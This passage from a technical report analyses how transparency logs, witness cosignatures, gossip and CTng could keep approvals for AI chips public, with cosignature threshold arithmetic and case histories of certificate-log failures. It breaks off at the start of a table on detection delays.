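The chip has saved the hidden tree's root, and no consistency proof can connect that root to a later public checkpoint. The attacker must therefore issue every future approval for that chip from the hidden tree. If the chip's checkpoint ever becomes public, the log's signatures on the two conflicting checkpoints will prove the fraud.

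That gives little protection if the attacker also controls the victim's connection. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) gives the example of a government that intercepts its own citizens' traffic and tries to stop anyone from reporting it. A data centre operator has similar control over its chips.

### Why gossip was hardly deployed

Readers of a log can expose a split view through gossip, which means comparing the checkpoints they have seen. Conventional gossip protocols need a managed list of members or a separate network, so a 2015 paper proposed that browsers exchange log data over connections they already make. *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) would have routers and similar equipment collect any checkpoints that pass through them unencrypted. An attacker who didn't know which routers were collecting would struggle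 to show every observer the same false tree.

*CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has standardised or deployed the gossip protocols proposed for Certificate Transparency. An Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) working group produced a draft, but the IETF now lists the group as concluded. *CTng* also reports that these schemes become harder to run as more parties join. Privacy is another problem, as it is with SCT auditing.

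Gossip also works only after the fact, and only if the victim can reach someone honest. Syta and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls a victim's internet access can block the comparison until the victim moves to another network. A laptop may change networks within hours, but a chip in a server rack might never do so. Treitz's analysis showed that comparing checkpoints can expose a dishonest log without revealing which authority signed the hidden certificate.

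Gossip has the advantage that anyone can take part. A group of witnesses has to be selective, because otherwise an attacker could set up thousands of fake witnesses. Syta and colleagues therefore regard gossip as a complement to witnesses.

### Collecting signatures in advance

Syta and colleagues proposed making the comparison earlier, before any device relies on a signature. In their system, CoSi, an authority publishes a list of witnesses and their public keys. Before signing a statement, the authority sends it to the witnesses, who check it and add their own signatures, called cosignatures. Devices reject any statement with too few cosignatures. A thief with the authority's key must either control enough witnesses or show the forged statement to honest ones.

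A device can check the cosignatures without contacting anyone, so blocking its connection doesn't help the attacker. If at most *f* witnesses are dishonest, *f* + 1 cosignatures guarantee that at least one honest witness has seen the statement.

Ordinary signatures from 8,192 witnesses, at 64 bytes each, would take up 524,288 bytes, so CoSi combines them into one using a Schnorr multisignature. This relies on a mathematical group with a fixed element G, in which anyone can compute G^x from x but nobody knows a practical way to recover x from G^x.

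1. Each witness *i* has a secret number xᵢ and publishes Xᵢ = G^xᵢ. The product of all these public keys is X.
2. For each statement S, every witness picks a new random number vᵢ and sends Vᵢ = G^vᵢ. The product of these values is V.
3. The authority computes c = H(V ‖ S) and sends it to the witnesses.
4. Each witness returns rᵢ = vᵢ − c·xᵢ, and the authority adds the replies to get r.
5. The signature is the pair (c, r). A device computes G^r · X^c and checks that hashing the result together with S gives c.

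The last step recovers V because the exponent of G^r is the sum of the vᵢ minus c times the sum of the xᵢ, and multiplying by X^c cancels the second term. Every witness must prove that it knows its own secret key. Otherwise, a dishonest witness could choose a public key that cancels out another's and produce signatures that seem to include both.

The witnesses pass messages along a branching tree, so none of them has to handle thousands of replies. If some are offline, the signature lists them and the device leaves out their keys. With nearly all witnesses present, a signature is less than 100 bytes. In the worst case it needs one extra bit per witness, for a total of about 1,100 bytes with 8,192 witnesses.

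Syta and colleagues tested CoSi with up to 33,825 simulated witnesses on 32 machines, adding a 200-millisecond delay to each round trip. With 8,192 witnesses, a signing round took slightly over 2 seconds on average and always less than 3. Collecting each witness's signature separately became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. Adding CoSi to Google's certificate log software took about 315 lines of code and less than a week of one person's work. These results show that the cryptography can handle far more witnesses than anyone is likely to recruit. All the simulated witnesses ran in one testbed, so the tests don't show how to find thousands of independent organisations.

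CoSi's witnesses could also check a statement before signing it, for instance by rebuilding a program from its source code. Since this might take hours, Syta and colleagues suggest collecting two cosignatures, one showing that the witness has seen the statement and another that it has checked it. For AI chips, witnesses could give both for a new proof checker that they had rebuilt, but only the first for a specification whose safety they couldn't judge.

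### The witness protocol in use today

Today's witnesses do a much smaller job. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, an open specification for witness software, requires a witness to remember only the latest checkpoint it has cosigned for each log. At about 40 bytes each, the checkpoints of 50,000 logs would take up only about 2 megabytes. When a log has a new checkpoint, the exchange goes as follows:

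1. The log operator sends the witness the new checkpoint, the size of the last one the witness cosigned and a consistency proof between the two.
2. The witness checks that it knows the log and that the log's signature is valid.
3. It compares the old size with its own record. If they differ, it refuses and replies with the size it has on record.
4. It verifies the consistency proof. If the proof fails, it refuses.
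5. If the two sizes are equal, it checks that the root hashes are equal too.
6. It saves the new checkpoint and returns a cosignature with a timestamp.

In the attack above, an honest witness that had cosigned the public tree at 1,001 entries would refuse the hidden tree at step 5. It may also keep the refused request, which can serve as evidence because it carries the log's signature on a conflicting root.

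The witness must check the old size and save the new one as one indivisible operation. Suppose its saved size for a log is 990 entries when two requests arrive together, for 1,000 and 1,005 entries. If the software checks both against 990, saves 1,005 and then saves 1,000, the saved size has gone down. The operator could then ask the witness to cosign a different tree of 1,005 entries, and an honest witness would have signed two conflicting histories.

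Niels (2022) argued on Sigsum's mailing list that a single cosignature shows only what the witness has on record, since it could be the witness's first for that log. Two cosignatures from the same witness show that the larger tree still contains everything in the smaller one.

He also pointed out that the device and the monitor must rely on the same witnesses. If their lists don't overlap, a log operator can show each group of witnesses a different tree, and every signature will be genuine. He suggested making the operator commit to a checkpoint before learning which witness was asking for it. In today's protocol the operator contacts the witnesses, so it always knows which witness will receive a checkpoint.

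A monitor that accepts checkpoints without cosignatures is no safer. The attacker could get every honest witness to cosign the hidden tree, send that tree to the chip, and give the monitor a different tree signed only by the log. The protocol's paper lists this as an open problem and says that monitors may need more cosignatures than devices do.

Even a monitor that checks cosignatures can fall behind. Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021) considers an attacker who can't split the log but controls the servers a monitor downloads from. By feeding the monitor old checkpoints, the attacker can delay its discovery of a bad entry. With timestamps on cosignatures, the monitor can raise an alarm if the newest checkpoint it has received is a day old.

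### How many cosignatures to require

Suppose a device accepts a checkpoint with *k* valid cosignatures from a list of *n* witnesses, of which *f* are dishonest. An honest witness signs at most one of two conflicting trees, and a dishonest one may sign both. If *a* honest witnesses sign the public tree and *b* sign the hidden one, then *a* + *b* is at most *n* − *f*. Both trees pass if *a* + *f* and *b* + *f* are each at least *k*. Adding these two conditions gives:

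2*k* ≤ *a* + *b* + 2*f* ≤ *n* + *f*

A split view is therefore possible only if 2*k* ≤ *n* + *f*, and the device is safe if 2*k* > *n* + *f*.

Dishonest witnesses can also refuse to sign. New checkpoints then get enough cosignatures only if the honest witnesses can supply all *k*, so *k* ≤ *n* − *f*. To meet both requirements, 2(*n* − *f*) must be more than *n* + *f*, which simplifies to *n* > 3*f*.

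With ten witnesses (*n*), three of them dishonest (*f*), and seven required cosignatures (*k*), 2*k* is 14 and *n* + *f* is 13, so the system is safe. The seven honest witnesses can also keep it running on their own. The attacker's best option is to get four honest witnesses to sign one tree and three to sign the other. The three dishonest witnesses sign both, which gives the trees seven and six cosignatures, so only one passes. If the device required six, both would pass.

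If three of nine witnesses are dishonest, no value of *k* works. Safety requires 2*k* > 12, so *k* must be at least seven, but only six witnesses are honest. If the device accepts six cosignatures, the attacker can show one tree to three honest witnesses and a different tree to the other three, then add the three dishonest cosignatures to each. If the device requires seven, the dishonest witnesses can block every new checkpoint by refusing to sign.

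| Witnesses | Dishonest witnesses the system can tolerate | Cosignatures to require |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | 2 | 6 or 7 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 13 | 4 | 9 |

A simple majority is therefore not enough. In another post to Sigsum's list, Möller warned about a policy of five out of eight. Two dishonest witnesses can defeat it by signing both trees while the six honest ones split three and three, which gives each tree five cosignatures. It withstands only one dishonest witness, while six out of eight withstands two. Syta and colleagues apply the same arithmetic at a larger scale, where more than 3,000 witnesses could withstand 1,000 colluding ones.

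The chip's designers could give up one of the two requirements by making chips require every witness's cosignature. One honest witness would then be enough to prevent a split view, but any witness could stop all new approvals. Requiring every cosignature would help against the secret extensions described earlier. If each state ran a witness, no state could log an extension without the others learning that the log had grown. But any state could also lock every chip by refusing to cosign until the current approvals expired, which the lower signature threshold for extensions was meant to prevent. A witness has no legitimate reason to refuse a consistent checkpoint, so a refusal would at least be conspicuous.

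Syta and colleagues suggest a fallback for phone makers who fear that witnesses could hold them to ransom by withholding cosignatures. The phone would require many cosignatures for automatic updates but few or none if the owner unlocked it and installed the update by hand. This makes sense when the owner is the likely victim. In a data centre, the person installing updates by hand may work for the party with something to hide, so the same exception would defeat the check.

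Requiring more cosignatures adds little data. A quantum computer could break the mathematics behind CoSi's combined signature, so the current protocol recommends the post-quantum scheme ML-DSA-44, with a separate signature from each witness. With seven cosignatures and the log's own signature, the bundle for a chip licence would be about 21 kilobytes.

### Witnesses that one government can compel

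The arithmetic works as if each witness could turn dishonest independently. If five of ten witnesses are in one country, one secret order could compel all five, and *f* would go from zero to five in a day. With *k* at seven, 2*k* is 14 and *n* + *f* is 15, so both trees can pass. The five honest witnesses split two and three between the trees, and the five compelled witnesses sign both, bringing the totals to seven and eight.

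Syta and colleagues propose dividing witnesses into geopolitical regions, each with its own threshold, and requiring signatures from a certain number of regions. For example, twelve witnesses could form four regions of three. A region counts as having signed if two of its witnesses sign, and the device requires three regions. If one government controls all the witnesses in its region and the other regions are honest, the hidden tree fails, just as a threshold of three out of four individual witnesses withstands one dishonest witness. The government would do better to compel one witness in each region. Each region would then have one dishonest witness and two honest ones, so the attacker could get two signatures for each tree in every region, and both trees would pass. Placing witnesses in different regions therefore helps only if a government's influence stays mostly within its own region.

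Common ownership creates the same problem. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes the ArmoredWitness, a small device with open-source hardware and software that a volunteer can plug in at home or at work. Custodians around the world had 15 of them, which made it harder to coerce any one team in person. But the article identifies Google's TrustFabric team, which operates the network, as the only "reputational unit" behind it. A device that trusted all 15 keys would in practice trust one organisation's firmware.

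Some systems deliberately put all the cosigners under one organisation. *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (Chopra and Rathi, 2026) adapts Merkle Tree Certificates for the internal network of a phone company, which owns the certificate authority, the cosigners and the devices that check certificates. This arrangement makes certificates smaller, but it lets the company create any split view it likes. Witnesses run by an AI developer for its own chips would give outsiders equally little protection against split views.

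### Entries that the log withholds

A witness checks hashes and never sees the entries. A log operator can therefore add the hash of a harmful specification to the tree as entry 1,001, get honest witnesses to cosign the checkpoint, send the specification to the chip and refuse to give it to anyone else. Everybody sees the same root, so there is no split view. Monitors can tell that an entry is missing because the tree size in the checkpoint is 1,001, but they can't read it, and the operator can blame a broken server.

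This is less of a problem with CoSi, whose witnesses receive the statement itself and may publish their own copies of an authority's log. Today's equivalent is a mirror, which cosigns a checkpoint only after copying all the entries. *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, the specification for the signature format, allows a cosigner to vouch for more than consistency. It also allows devices to rely on a particular cosigner's additional guarantees if those guarantees are known.

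If up to *f* mirrors might be dishonest, a device needs cosignatures from *f* + 1 mirrors to be sure that at least one honest mirror has a full copy. This is fewer than the number of witnesses needed to prevent a split view, but it is enough to expose one if monitors read every mirror that devices accept. Two honest mirrors might cosign different trees, but each would publish its copy, so every entry that a device accepted would be public. Chrome's provisional rule for Merkle Tree Certificates, which requires one mirror in addition to the authority, depends on the chosen mirror being honest.

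Mirrors need much more storage than witnesses, but approvals for AI chips would take up far less space than web certificates. If each licence took 1,000 bytes, the four million issued each year would add 4 gigabytes to a mirror. Specifications and checker versions would add almost nothing, so dozens of universities or regulators could keep complete copies.

### Software that counts one log twice

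A sound policy can also fail because of a programming mistake. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-49834* reproduces a security advisory about a flaw in software for verifying Sigstore signatures. Users could require evidence from two or more logs, so that compromising one log would not be enough. But the software counted valid entries instead of distinct logs, so a single compromised log could meet the requirement by forging several entries at different positions.

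The same mistake affected certificate logs, where the software could count one log several times if that log had signed several of a certificate's timestamps. The advisory rates the flaw as medium severity, at 5.9 out of 10. Version 1.1.5 fixed it, and users who couldn't upgrade had no workaround except to rely on trusted logs. Sigstore's own signing tool, Cosign, was unaffected because it requires only one log, but for the same reason it didn't protect users against a compromised log.

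The flexHEG update check counts each approver only once. A chip would need the same rule for witnesses, and should count an organisation that holds several keys as one witness. If engineers found a bug in this counting after the chips had shipped, they would have to fix it with a firmware update, which would have to pass the faulty check.

### CTng and monitors that check one another

Kong and colleagues presented CTng, a redesign of Certificate Transparency, at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. It gives the work of witnesses and mirrors to the monitors. A browser trusts a log's checkpoint only if enough monitors have signed it, and the monitors sign in the following way:

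1. At regular intervals, each log sends every monitor a new signed checkpoint along with all the certificates it covers.
2. Each monitor immediately forwards the first valid checkpoint it receives to the others.
3. It then waits for twice the longest time that a message should take to cross the network of monitors.
4. If a conflicting checkpoint arrives, the two together prove that the log has cheated, and the monitor doesn't sign.
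5. If none arrives and the monitor has all the certificates, it signs its share.
6. Once *f* + 1 monitors have signed, the shares combine into one signature that browsers can check.

A monitor that receives nothing from a log in time signs an accusation, and *f* + 1 accusations also count as proof of misbehaviour. At most *f* monitors are dishonest, so dishonest monitors alone can't condemn an honest log.

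To tolerate *f* dishonest monitors, CTng needs only 2*f* + 1 monitors, whereas ordinary witnessing needs at least 3*f* + 1 witnesses. For *f* = 3, that means seven monitors and four signatures instead of ten witnesses and seven cosignatures. CTng can use fewer because honest monitors learn of any conflict during the waiting period, before they sign. This requires that messages between honest monitors arrive within a known time and that their clocks roughly agree.

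If an attacker could delay those messages for longer than the waiting period, the guarantee would fail. In the example with seven monitors, the four honest ones could split two and two, and the three dishonest ones could sign both trees, giving each five signatures, one more than it needs. Certificate monitors with good connections may reasonably rely on prompt delivery. States that witness one another's AI approvals might have less reason to, because some of them control the networks the messages would cross. They could lengthen the waiting period from seconds to days, and the delay would matter little for a specification that takes months to negotiate. But the guarantee would still fail if an attacker could cut a cable for a week.

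Kong and colleagues tested a prototype on virtual machines with 32 monitors, eight logs and 400,000 new certificates an hour, slightly more than the web's actual rate in December 2024. With *f* set to 3, the last honest monitor finished after 32.77 seconds. With *f* set to 8, it took 67.11 seconds, or 34.51 seconds if the logs sent each monitor coded fragments that the monitors could reassemble. The test used synthetic certificates, and they say they have yet to complete a full formal proof or try the system across distant locations with real traffic.

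Browsers would download the signed checkpoints and a list of revoked certificates once per period, which comes to 249 kilobytes a day with daily updates. A browser could then check certificates without revealing which sites its user visits, which avoids the privacy problem that held back gossip.

### Who runs witnesses in 2026

Google's TrustFabric team created OmniWitness, the first large witness network. Its volunteers watched logs including Go's checksum database, Sigsum, Sigstore and Google's log of Pixel images. According to transparency.dev, the team had trouble reliably sending everyone new software versions and changes to the list of logs, and it built the ArmoredWitness partly to fix this.

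Operators now share lists of logs through a project called the Witness Network. A log's operator applies to join a list, and the witnesses that follow that list pick up the change automatically. Geomys' witness updates its lists every 15 minutes, according to *The Navigli Staging Witness*. Sharing lists removes much of the administrative work, but whoever maintains them influences many witnesses at once.

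The public witnesses are still mostly for testing. TrustFabric's page on transparency.dev lists a production witness as in preparation, alongside development witnesses and staging witnesses, which are trial versions that closely resemble the final service. IPng Networks, which also runs certificate logs, has tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests a second. It promises best-effort support for that witness until December 2029, but its production witness has no launch date. Geomys, which develops the log software Sunlight, uses its staging witness to try out new versions, so it warns users to expect bugs. It monitors whether the witness is running, but nobody gets an alert at night if it stops.

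A chip that had to withstand one dishonest witness would need at least four witnesses, so these three organisations would not be enough. They also have no contractual duty to keep a stranger's log running, though TrustFabric invites anyone who needs guaranteed service to get in touch. If AI chips refused approvals without fresh cosignatures, a weekend outage at a volunteer's witness could contribute to a shutdown of data centres. The parties to the scheme would probably have to pay for their own witnesses and agree in advance on who would replace one that failed.

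## When log operators fail, and how few there are

Witnesses are useful only while the log works, and logs break fairly often. *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, by Andrew Ayer, lists 23 failures of certificate logs between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. Ayer runs SSLMate, whose monitoring service, Cert Spotter, downloads the logs and looks for false certificates.

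| What went wrong | Failures | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| The operator signed an SCT and never added the certificate | 6 | 6 |
| The operator added certificates after the merge deadline | 5 | 0 |
| An outage lasted several days | 5 | 3 |
| The operator signed a checkpoint that contradicted the log's entries or another checkpoint | 4 | 4 |
| The operator lost data | 1 | 1 |
| Two parts of the same entry contradicted each other | 1 | 1 |
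| Someone compromised the log's private key | 1 | 1 |

Ayer attributes only one failure, a key compromise in 2020, to a security breach. Four failures left contradictory checkpoints, similar to the evidence a split view would leave. A flipped bit caused one of them, in a log called Yeti 2022, and operators' mistakes caused the other three. In 2016 an operator reused a log's key for a test log. In 2017 another operator botched the recovery of a database. In 2020 an operator connected a test log to its live logs' storage system, which ruined two of the live logs.

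Google Chrome says it treats every serious violation as though it were deliberate, and stops relying on the log, because the signatures look the same whether the cause was an accident or an attack. AI approvals would need a similar rule. If other states caught a state's approval log showing two different trees, that state could blame a misconfigured test server, and the history of certificate logs would make the excuse believable.

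### The flipped bit in Yeti 2022

On 30 June 2021, Cert Spotter downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries of Yeti 2022, a log run by DigiCert, and calculated a root hash that differed from the one DigiCert had signed. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) traces the mismatch to entry 65,562,066, whose hash was not in the tree. DigiCert reported that a single bit had changed before it signed the checkpoint. Ayer tested this by calculating the correct hash and flipping each of its bits in turn. Flipping the lowest bit of the first byte gave a hash that was in the tree and led to the signed root. The cause was probably a hardware error or a cosmic ray.

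DigiCert could not repair the log. It could not find a replacement entry that matched the wrong hash without reversing SHA-256. If it corrected the hash instead, it would have to sign a second root for the same tree size, which would have been proof of cheating. DigiCert stopped adding entries, and the browsers prepared to drop the log.

Witnesses would not have caught this error, because the tree had grown correctly from its earlier checkpoints, with one wrong hash inside it, and every consistency proof would have passed. A mirror that compared the entries with the root would have refused to cosign. If the log had held AI approvals, the damaged approval's inclusion proof would have failed and chips would have rejected it, but the other approvals would have verified normally.

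### Certificates that operators accepted and lost

With the older type of log, an operator misses the merge deadline if its database falls behind, and breaks its signed promise to include a certificate if the database loses it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the operator lost the certificate by accident or omitted it as an attack.

*Retiring DigiCert Nessie2023* (Thompson, 2023) describes an August 2023 case in which Chrome's SCT auditing and Cloudflare's monitoring independently found certificates that DigiCert had promised to log but had not. The known cases all dated from one half-hour, but the Chrome team could not compile a complete list. *Announcing the retirement of Sectigo Mammoth 2024 H1 Log* (Ibarra Lopez, 2024) reports that in January 2024, Chrome's monitoring found certificates missing from a log run by the certificate authority Sectigo. Sectigo had run short of disk space, which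 corrupted the database, and it could not recover the data.

DigiCert lost four more logs in 2025. The database for its Nessie 2025 log could handle 10,000 disk operations a second but needed at least 20,000, according to *DigiCert working to address log issues* (Blevins, 2025), a discussion thread that includes the company's own post-mortems. Google wrote to DigiCert on 17 March that its logs were missing merge deadlines, and the next day DigiCert's engineers reported no major problem. Automatic warnings about Nessie arrived between 20 and 30 March, but nobody acted on them until the 31st. The company blamed alert fatigue, gaps in training and unclear ownership.

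Two other DigiCert logs, Wyvern and Sphinx, had a different problem. Around 19 March, someone began submitting finished certificates in bulk, and these requests rose twelvefold at Wyvern and ninefold at Sphinx. DigiCert had set no limit on them. DeBlasio (2025), in *Retiring DigiCert Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1 in Chrome*, reports that even after the servers' error rates returned to normal, Chrome's auditing kept finding many certificates that the logs had promised to include but had not. The Chrome team retired all three logs in mid-April.

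Readers overloaded the fourth log, Yeti 2025. In *Problems monitoring Yeti2025* (2025), Bas Westerbaan of Cloudflare wrote that his monitor was downloading about 70 entries a second when it needed about 120 to keep up. It was already some 100 million entries behind and falling behind by another 4 million a day. Faster downloads would have made matters worse, because read traffic was slowing the software that added new certificates to the tree, as Blevins (2025) and his colleague Rick Roos explained in *DigiCert Yeti2025 issues*. DigiCert stopped accepting certificates on 29 April, added 12 database servers and reopened the log on 2 May. In July the log failed with what Ibarra Lopez (2025), in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*, calls "unrecoverable errors".

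A log of AI approvals would carry far less traffic. Four million chip licences a year come to about one every eight seconds, and submissions could be limited to the approvers, so a stranger could not flood the log. Operators could still leave alerts unanswered, though, and a log that receives only a few specifications a year may get even less of its operator's attention.

### Replacing the older design

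Operators of the newer static logs, which publish the tree as files, add each certificate to the tree before returning the SCT, so there is no gap between promise and entry. Aas accepts that this slows issuance slightly in exchange for avoiding a common cause of failure. Since April 2025, the Chrome team has admitted static logs on condition that their merge delay is at most one minute, according to Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*. If a static log is overloaded, authorities have to wait for SCTs, but the operator doesn't build up a backlog of certificates it has promised to add.

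Ayer estimates that three changes would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures: withholding SCTs until the operator has stored a signed checkpoint, keeping data in files instead of a database, and using software that detects configuration mistakes. Sunlight, a static log program, already detects a reused key and stops two servers from writing to the same log.

The changeover has been quick by the standards of web security. Ayer (2025) found in *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* that almost half the logs for certificates expiring in the first half of 2027 were static. Certificate authorities submit to them as before. Version 2.0 of the Certificate Transparency protocol was also meant to replace the original, but Ayer calls it "dead-on-arrival", partly because it was incompatible with existing software. *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes* (McPherrin,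 2026) reports that in January 2026 Let's Encrypt was shutting down its older logs for 2025.

### How a log enters and leaves service

Chrome's programme gives each log one of six states.

| State | Meaning | Do the log's SCTs count in Chrome? |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | The operator has applied, and Google is monitoring the log | No |
| Qualified | Up-to-date copies of Chrome recognise the log | Yes |
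| Usable | Every copy of Chrome that still enforces logging recognises it | Yes |
| ReadOnly | The operator keeps the log online and adds nothing to it | Yes |
| Retired | Authorities can no longer rely on it for new certificates, usually because of a violation | Only SCTs embedded in certificates before retirement, and only alongside one from a log still in service |
| Rejected | The log's certificates have all expired, or its application failed | No |

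A new log waits 70 days between Qualified and Usable. Google sends out a new list of logs daily, but some copies of Chrome go without updates for weeks. Under the *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a copy whose list is 70 days old stops requiring SCTs. After 70 days, every copy therefore either has a list that includes the new log or no longer requires SCTs. Monitoring before admission normally takes 30 days, so a replacement for a failed log needs about 100 days to become Usable.

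A chip with the same rule would accept unlogged approvals once its operator had withheld updates for ten weeks.

Apple keeps its own list of logs with its own states, and its checks differ from Chrome's. Safari also requires a certificate's expiry date to fall within the range the log is listed as covering. *GoDaddy Issues Thousands of Certificates That Don't Work in Safari (again)* (Ayer, 2025) reports that DigiCert gave Apple and Google an end date of 1 July 2026 for two logs that it had set to 7 July. Nobody noticed for almost a year. Then, on 30 May 2025, the certificate authority GoDaddy logged 5,079 certificates that expired in the six-day gap, and Safari rejected their SCTs. The wrong date caused this failure only in combination with a bug in GoDaddy's software, described in the company's incident report, *GoDaddy* (sdeitte, 2025). Since 2020, the bug had let GoDaddy's order of preference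 among logs override their expiry ranges.

### One log in service now, several at issuance

The way browsers apply the requirement for two or three SCTs lets certificates survive the loss of a log. At least one SCT must come from a log that is in service when the browser checks it, but the others only need to come from logs that were in service when they issued the SCTs.

Suppose a 90-day certificate has one SCT from a Google log and one from a DigiCert log, and the Chrome team retires the DigiCert log a month later. The certificate still works because the Google log is in service and both logs were in service at issuance. If the Google log failed too, the site would need a new certificate. Ayer considers this tolerable because sites have to replace certificates early for other, more common reasons, such as an authority's mistakes.

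The requirement for several logs at issuance protects websites from careless authorities, which might otherwise rely on a single log. Meeting it is weak evidence that a certificate is public. After the key compromise in 2020, whoever had the key could forge SCTs, yet browser makers only retired the log, so its SCTs continued to count towards the total. Someone with such a key could backdate a forged SCT and would then need only one dishonest operator of a log in service, whereas Treitz's omission attack needs two. The attack remains possible until the log moves to Rejected, after the certificates in it have expired.

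Log operators must also coordinate closures with browser makers. In January 2026 Filippo Valsorda shut down a log called Tuscolo 2025h2, whose certificates had all expired. Chrome still listed it as Usable, so monitors still expecting to read it were liable to raise false alarms (Valsorda, 2026, *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*). Ayer objected that such alarms dull people's response to real ones, and Valsorda put the entries back online. Joe DeBlasio of the Chrome team explained that staff changed log states by hand in batches and that the team was preparing to automate this.

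### The rejected certificates of December 2025

Certificates could last up to 398 days in late 2025, so by 29 November authorities needed logs that accepted certificates expiring in 2027. Several logs were ready, but four were not usable everywhere. Two were Google's own, and they joined Chrome's list 40 days late because someone on the Chrome team had set a 70-day timer instead of the usual 30 days for the monitoring period. The other two, run by DigiCert, were missing from Apple's list, and Ayer could not find out why.

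An authority could have avoided all four by downloading both lists and choosing logs marked Usable on each. Ayer searched SSLMate's 51-terabyte copy of the logs and, by 10 December, had found 16 authorities that had issued certificates some or all major browsers rejected. Certificates that depended on the DigiCert logs failed on Apple devices, and those that depended on Google's could fail in older copies of Chrome. Two of the 16 authorities, Cybertrust Japan and NAVER, had also copied data from static logs incorrectly, which invalidated the SCTs' signatures. A week after Ayer's first public warning, only five authorities had fixed their systems.

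IdenTrust, one of the five, later reported on Mozilla's Bugzilla that it had knowingly enabled a log that was only Qualified, and that some customers' visitors saw an error page. Reporting such cases is voluntary, because browser makers don't forbid authorities to issue unlogged certificates, although their browsers refuse those certificates.

These certificates were genuine, and the sites' owners had done nothing wrong. A check that blocks unlogged approvals will also block properly authorised ones whenever somebody mishandles the evidence. Website owners could get a replacement certificate from another authority the same day, but an operator whose AI chips rejected a new approval would have to wait for the approvers to log it again correctly. The chips would stop if the old approval expired first.

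### Seven or eight operators

Treitz counted seven log operators that Chrome and Firefox trust and eight that Safari trusts. Google, Cloudflare, DigiCert, Sectigo and Let's Encrypt have all run logs for the public web, and Geomys and IPng Networks are smaller newcomers. Each certificate goes into at least two logs, so the operators' shares of certificates add up to well over 100%. If authorities picked two of seven operators at random, each operator would receive 29% of certificates. Cloudflare's July 2026 figures imply that its Nimbus2026 log alone held about 61% of the eligible certificates Cloudflare knew of.

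Most logs also run on the same few programs. SSLMate counts 147 logs, including test logs, of which 99 use one of two programs written at Google and another three use a version that Cloudflare modified. A serious bug in Google's code could therefore affect several operators that are otherwise independent.

Having so few operators makes it harder to discipline one. When DigiCert suggested closing its Yeti 2025 log early because it might fail, DeBlasio agreed that it should close soon. But closing it immediately would have left DigiCert with no log for certificates expiring in the first half of 2025, and a replacement would have taken 100 days. He proposed keeping it open until July, if it lasted that long.

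Google operates logs, runs the service that audits SCTs, and makes the most widely used browser, Chrome. It also decides which logs Chrome accepts, and Firefox and Edge use the same list. Its policy allows it to remove logs "at any time, and for any reason". A dishonest Google would need the help of one authority and one other log operator to hide a certificate, and any audit reports from Chrome users would go to Google.

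However, the two-operator rule means Google's logs alone are not enough, and outsiders can check Google's work. Ayer reported the Yeti 2022 failure, and Cloudflare independently found the missing Nessie 2023 certificates. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer 2025) describes Google's near-real-time checks of the logs and a rota of engineers who aim to respond to problems within 24 hours. And since Google writes Chrome, it could already attack Chrome's users through an update without touching the logs.

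That last argument is sound for Chrome's users, who already have to trust Google, but it is weaker for Firefox users. It would fail for AI chips shared among rival states. The flexHEG design is meant to free those states from having to trust the manufacturer, so a manufacturer that also ran a log, chose the list of trusted logs and audited the results would defeat its purpose.

### A chip that outlives its logs

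A log for certificates expiring in the first half of 2027 must accept entries for about 19 months, from late November 2025 to the end of June 2027. Chips may stay in a data centre for much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new designs could take up to 7.9 years to displace older ones, which suggests that some chips would need working logs for a decade. An operator that opened a log every six months, as is usual on the web, would open 20 in that time.

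Suppose a chip trusts two logs run by different operators, and each log independently has a 5% chance of being retired in any year. If every new approval must appear in both logs, retiring either one blocks approvals, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75% a year. If the chip needs only one log in service, approvals stop only when both are retired, and the chance of that happening in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

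| Rule on the chip | Chance of a stoppage in one year | In ten years, replacing failed logs each year | In ten years, with no replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both logs must be in service | 9.75% | 64% | 64% |
| One log must be in service | 0.25% | 2.5% | 16% |

A retired log takes no new entries, so browsers' rule for old certificates is not enough by itself to achieve the lower figures. On the web, an authority switches to another log on the list. A chip with only two logs has to either keep spare logs on its list from the start or accept new approvals from the remaining log alone, in which case an attacker would need to control one log instead of two.

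The 0.25% figure also assumes that the two logs fail independently. If an event such as a bug in shared software had a 1% chance each year of ending both logs, and each log's overall risk stayed at 5%, the chance of losing both would rise to about 1.2%. DigiCert's logs used different software and databases, and three of them still failed in the same month.

If a million chips use the same list, the expected loss at 0.25% is 2,500 chips a year. But in 399 years out of 400, no chip would be affected, and in the remaining year all million would stop accepting new approvals and then lock as their current ones expired. A mistake in the list itself would also affect every chip. The wrong timer in December 2025 delayed Google's logs for every copy of Chrome, and also for Firefox and Edge.

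Giving chips different lists would reduce the number stranded at once. Ten logs make 45 possible pairs, so if designers divided the million chips evenly among them and two logs retired in one year, about 22,000 chips would be stranded. Some chips would be stranded more often than with a single shared list, since the chance of losing at least two of ten logs in a year is about 8.6%, but a data centre could probably work around the loss of 2% of its chips. The approvers would have to submit every approval to all ten logs, and monitors would have to read all ten. Ten independent operators is also more than either Chrome or Safari has for the whole web. A simpler precaution would be to send each change of list to a small fraction of chips first, which would expose mistakes in the list but would not help if the logs failed.

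## How long detection takes, and whether exposure deters

A working log makes an approval public, but devices keep acting on a harmful approval until somebody notices and blocks it. This delay has four parts. Publication lasts from the signature until outsiders can read the entry, and reading lasts until someone with a reason to care looks at it. Recognition lasts until that person sees that the entry is wrong, and response lasts until devices stop accepting the approval. Four incidents left records detailed enough to show how the delay was divided among these parts.

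| Case | First bad entry | Discovery | Delay | Slowest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec's certificate for google.com | 14 September 2015 | By 18 September 2015 | 4 days at most | None stands out |
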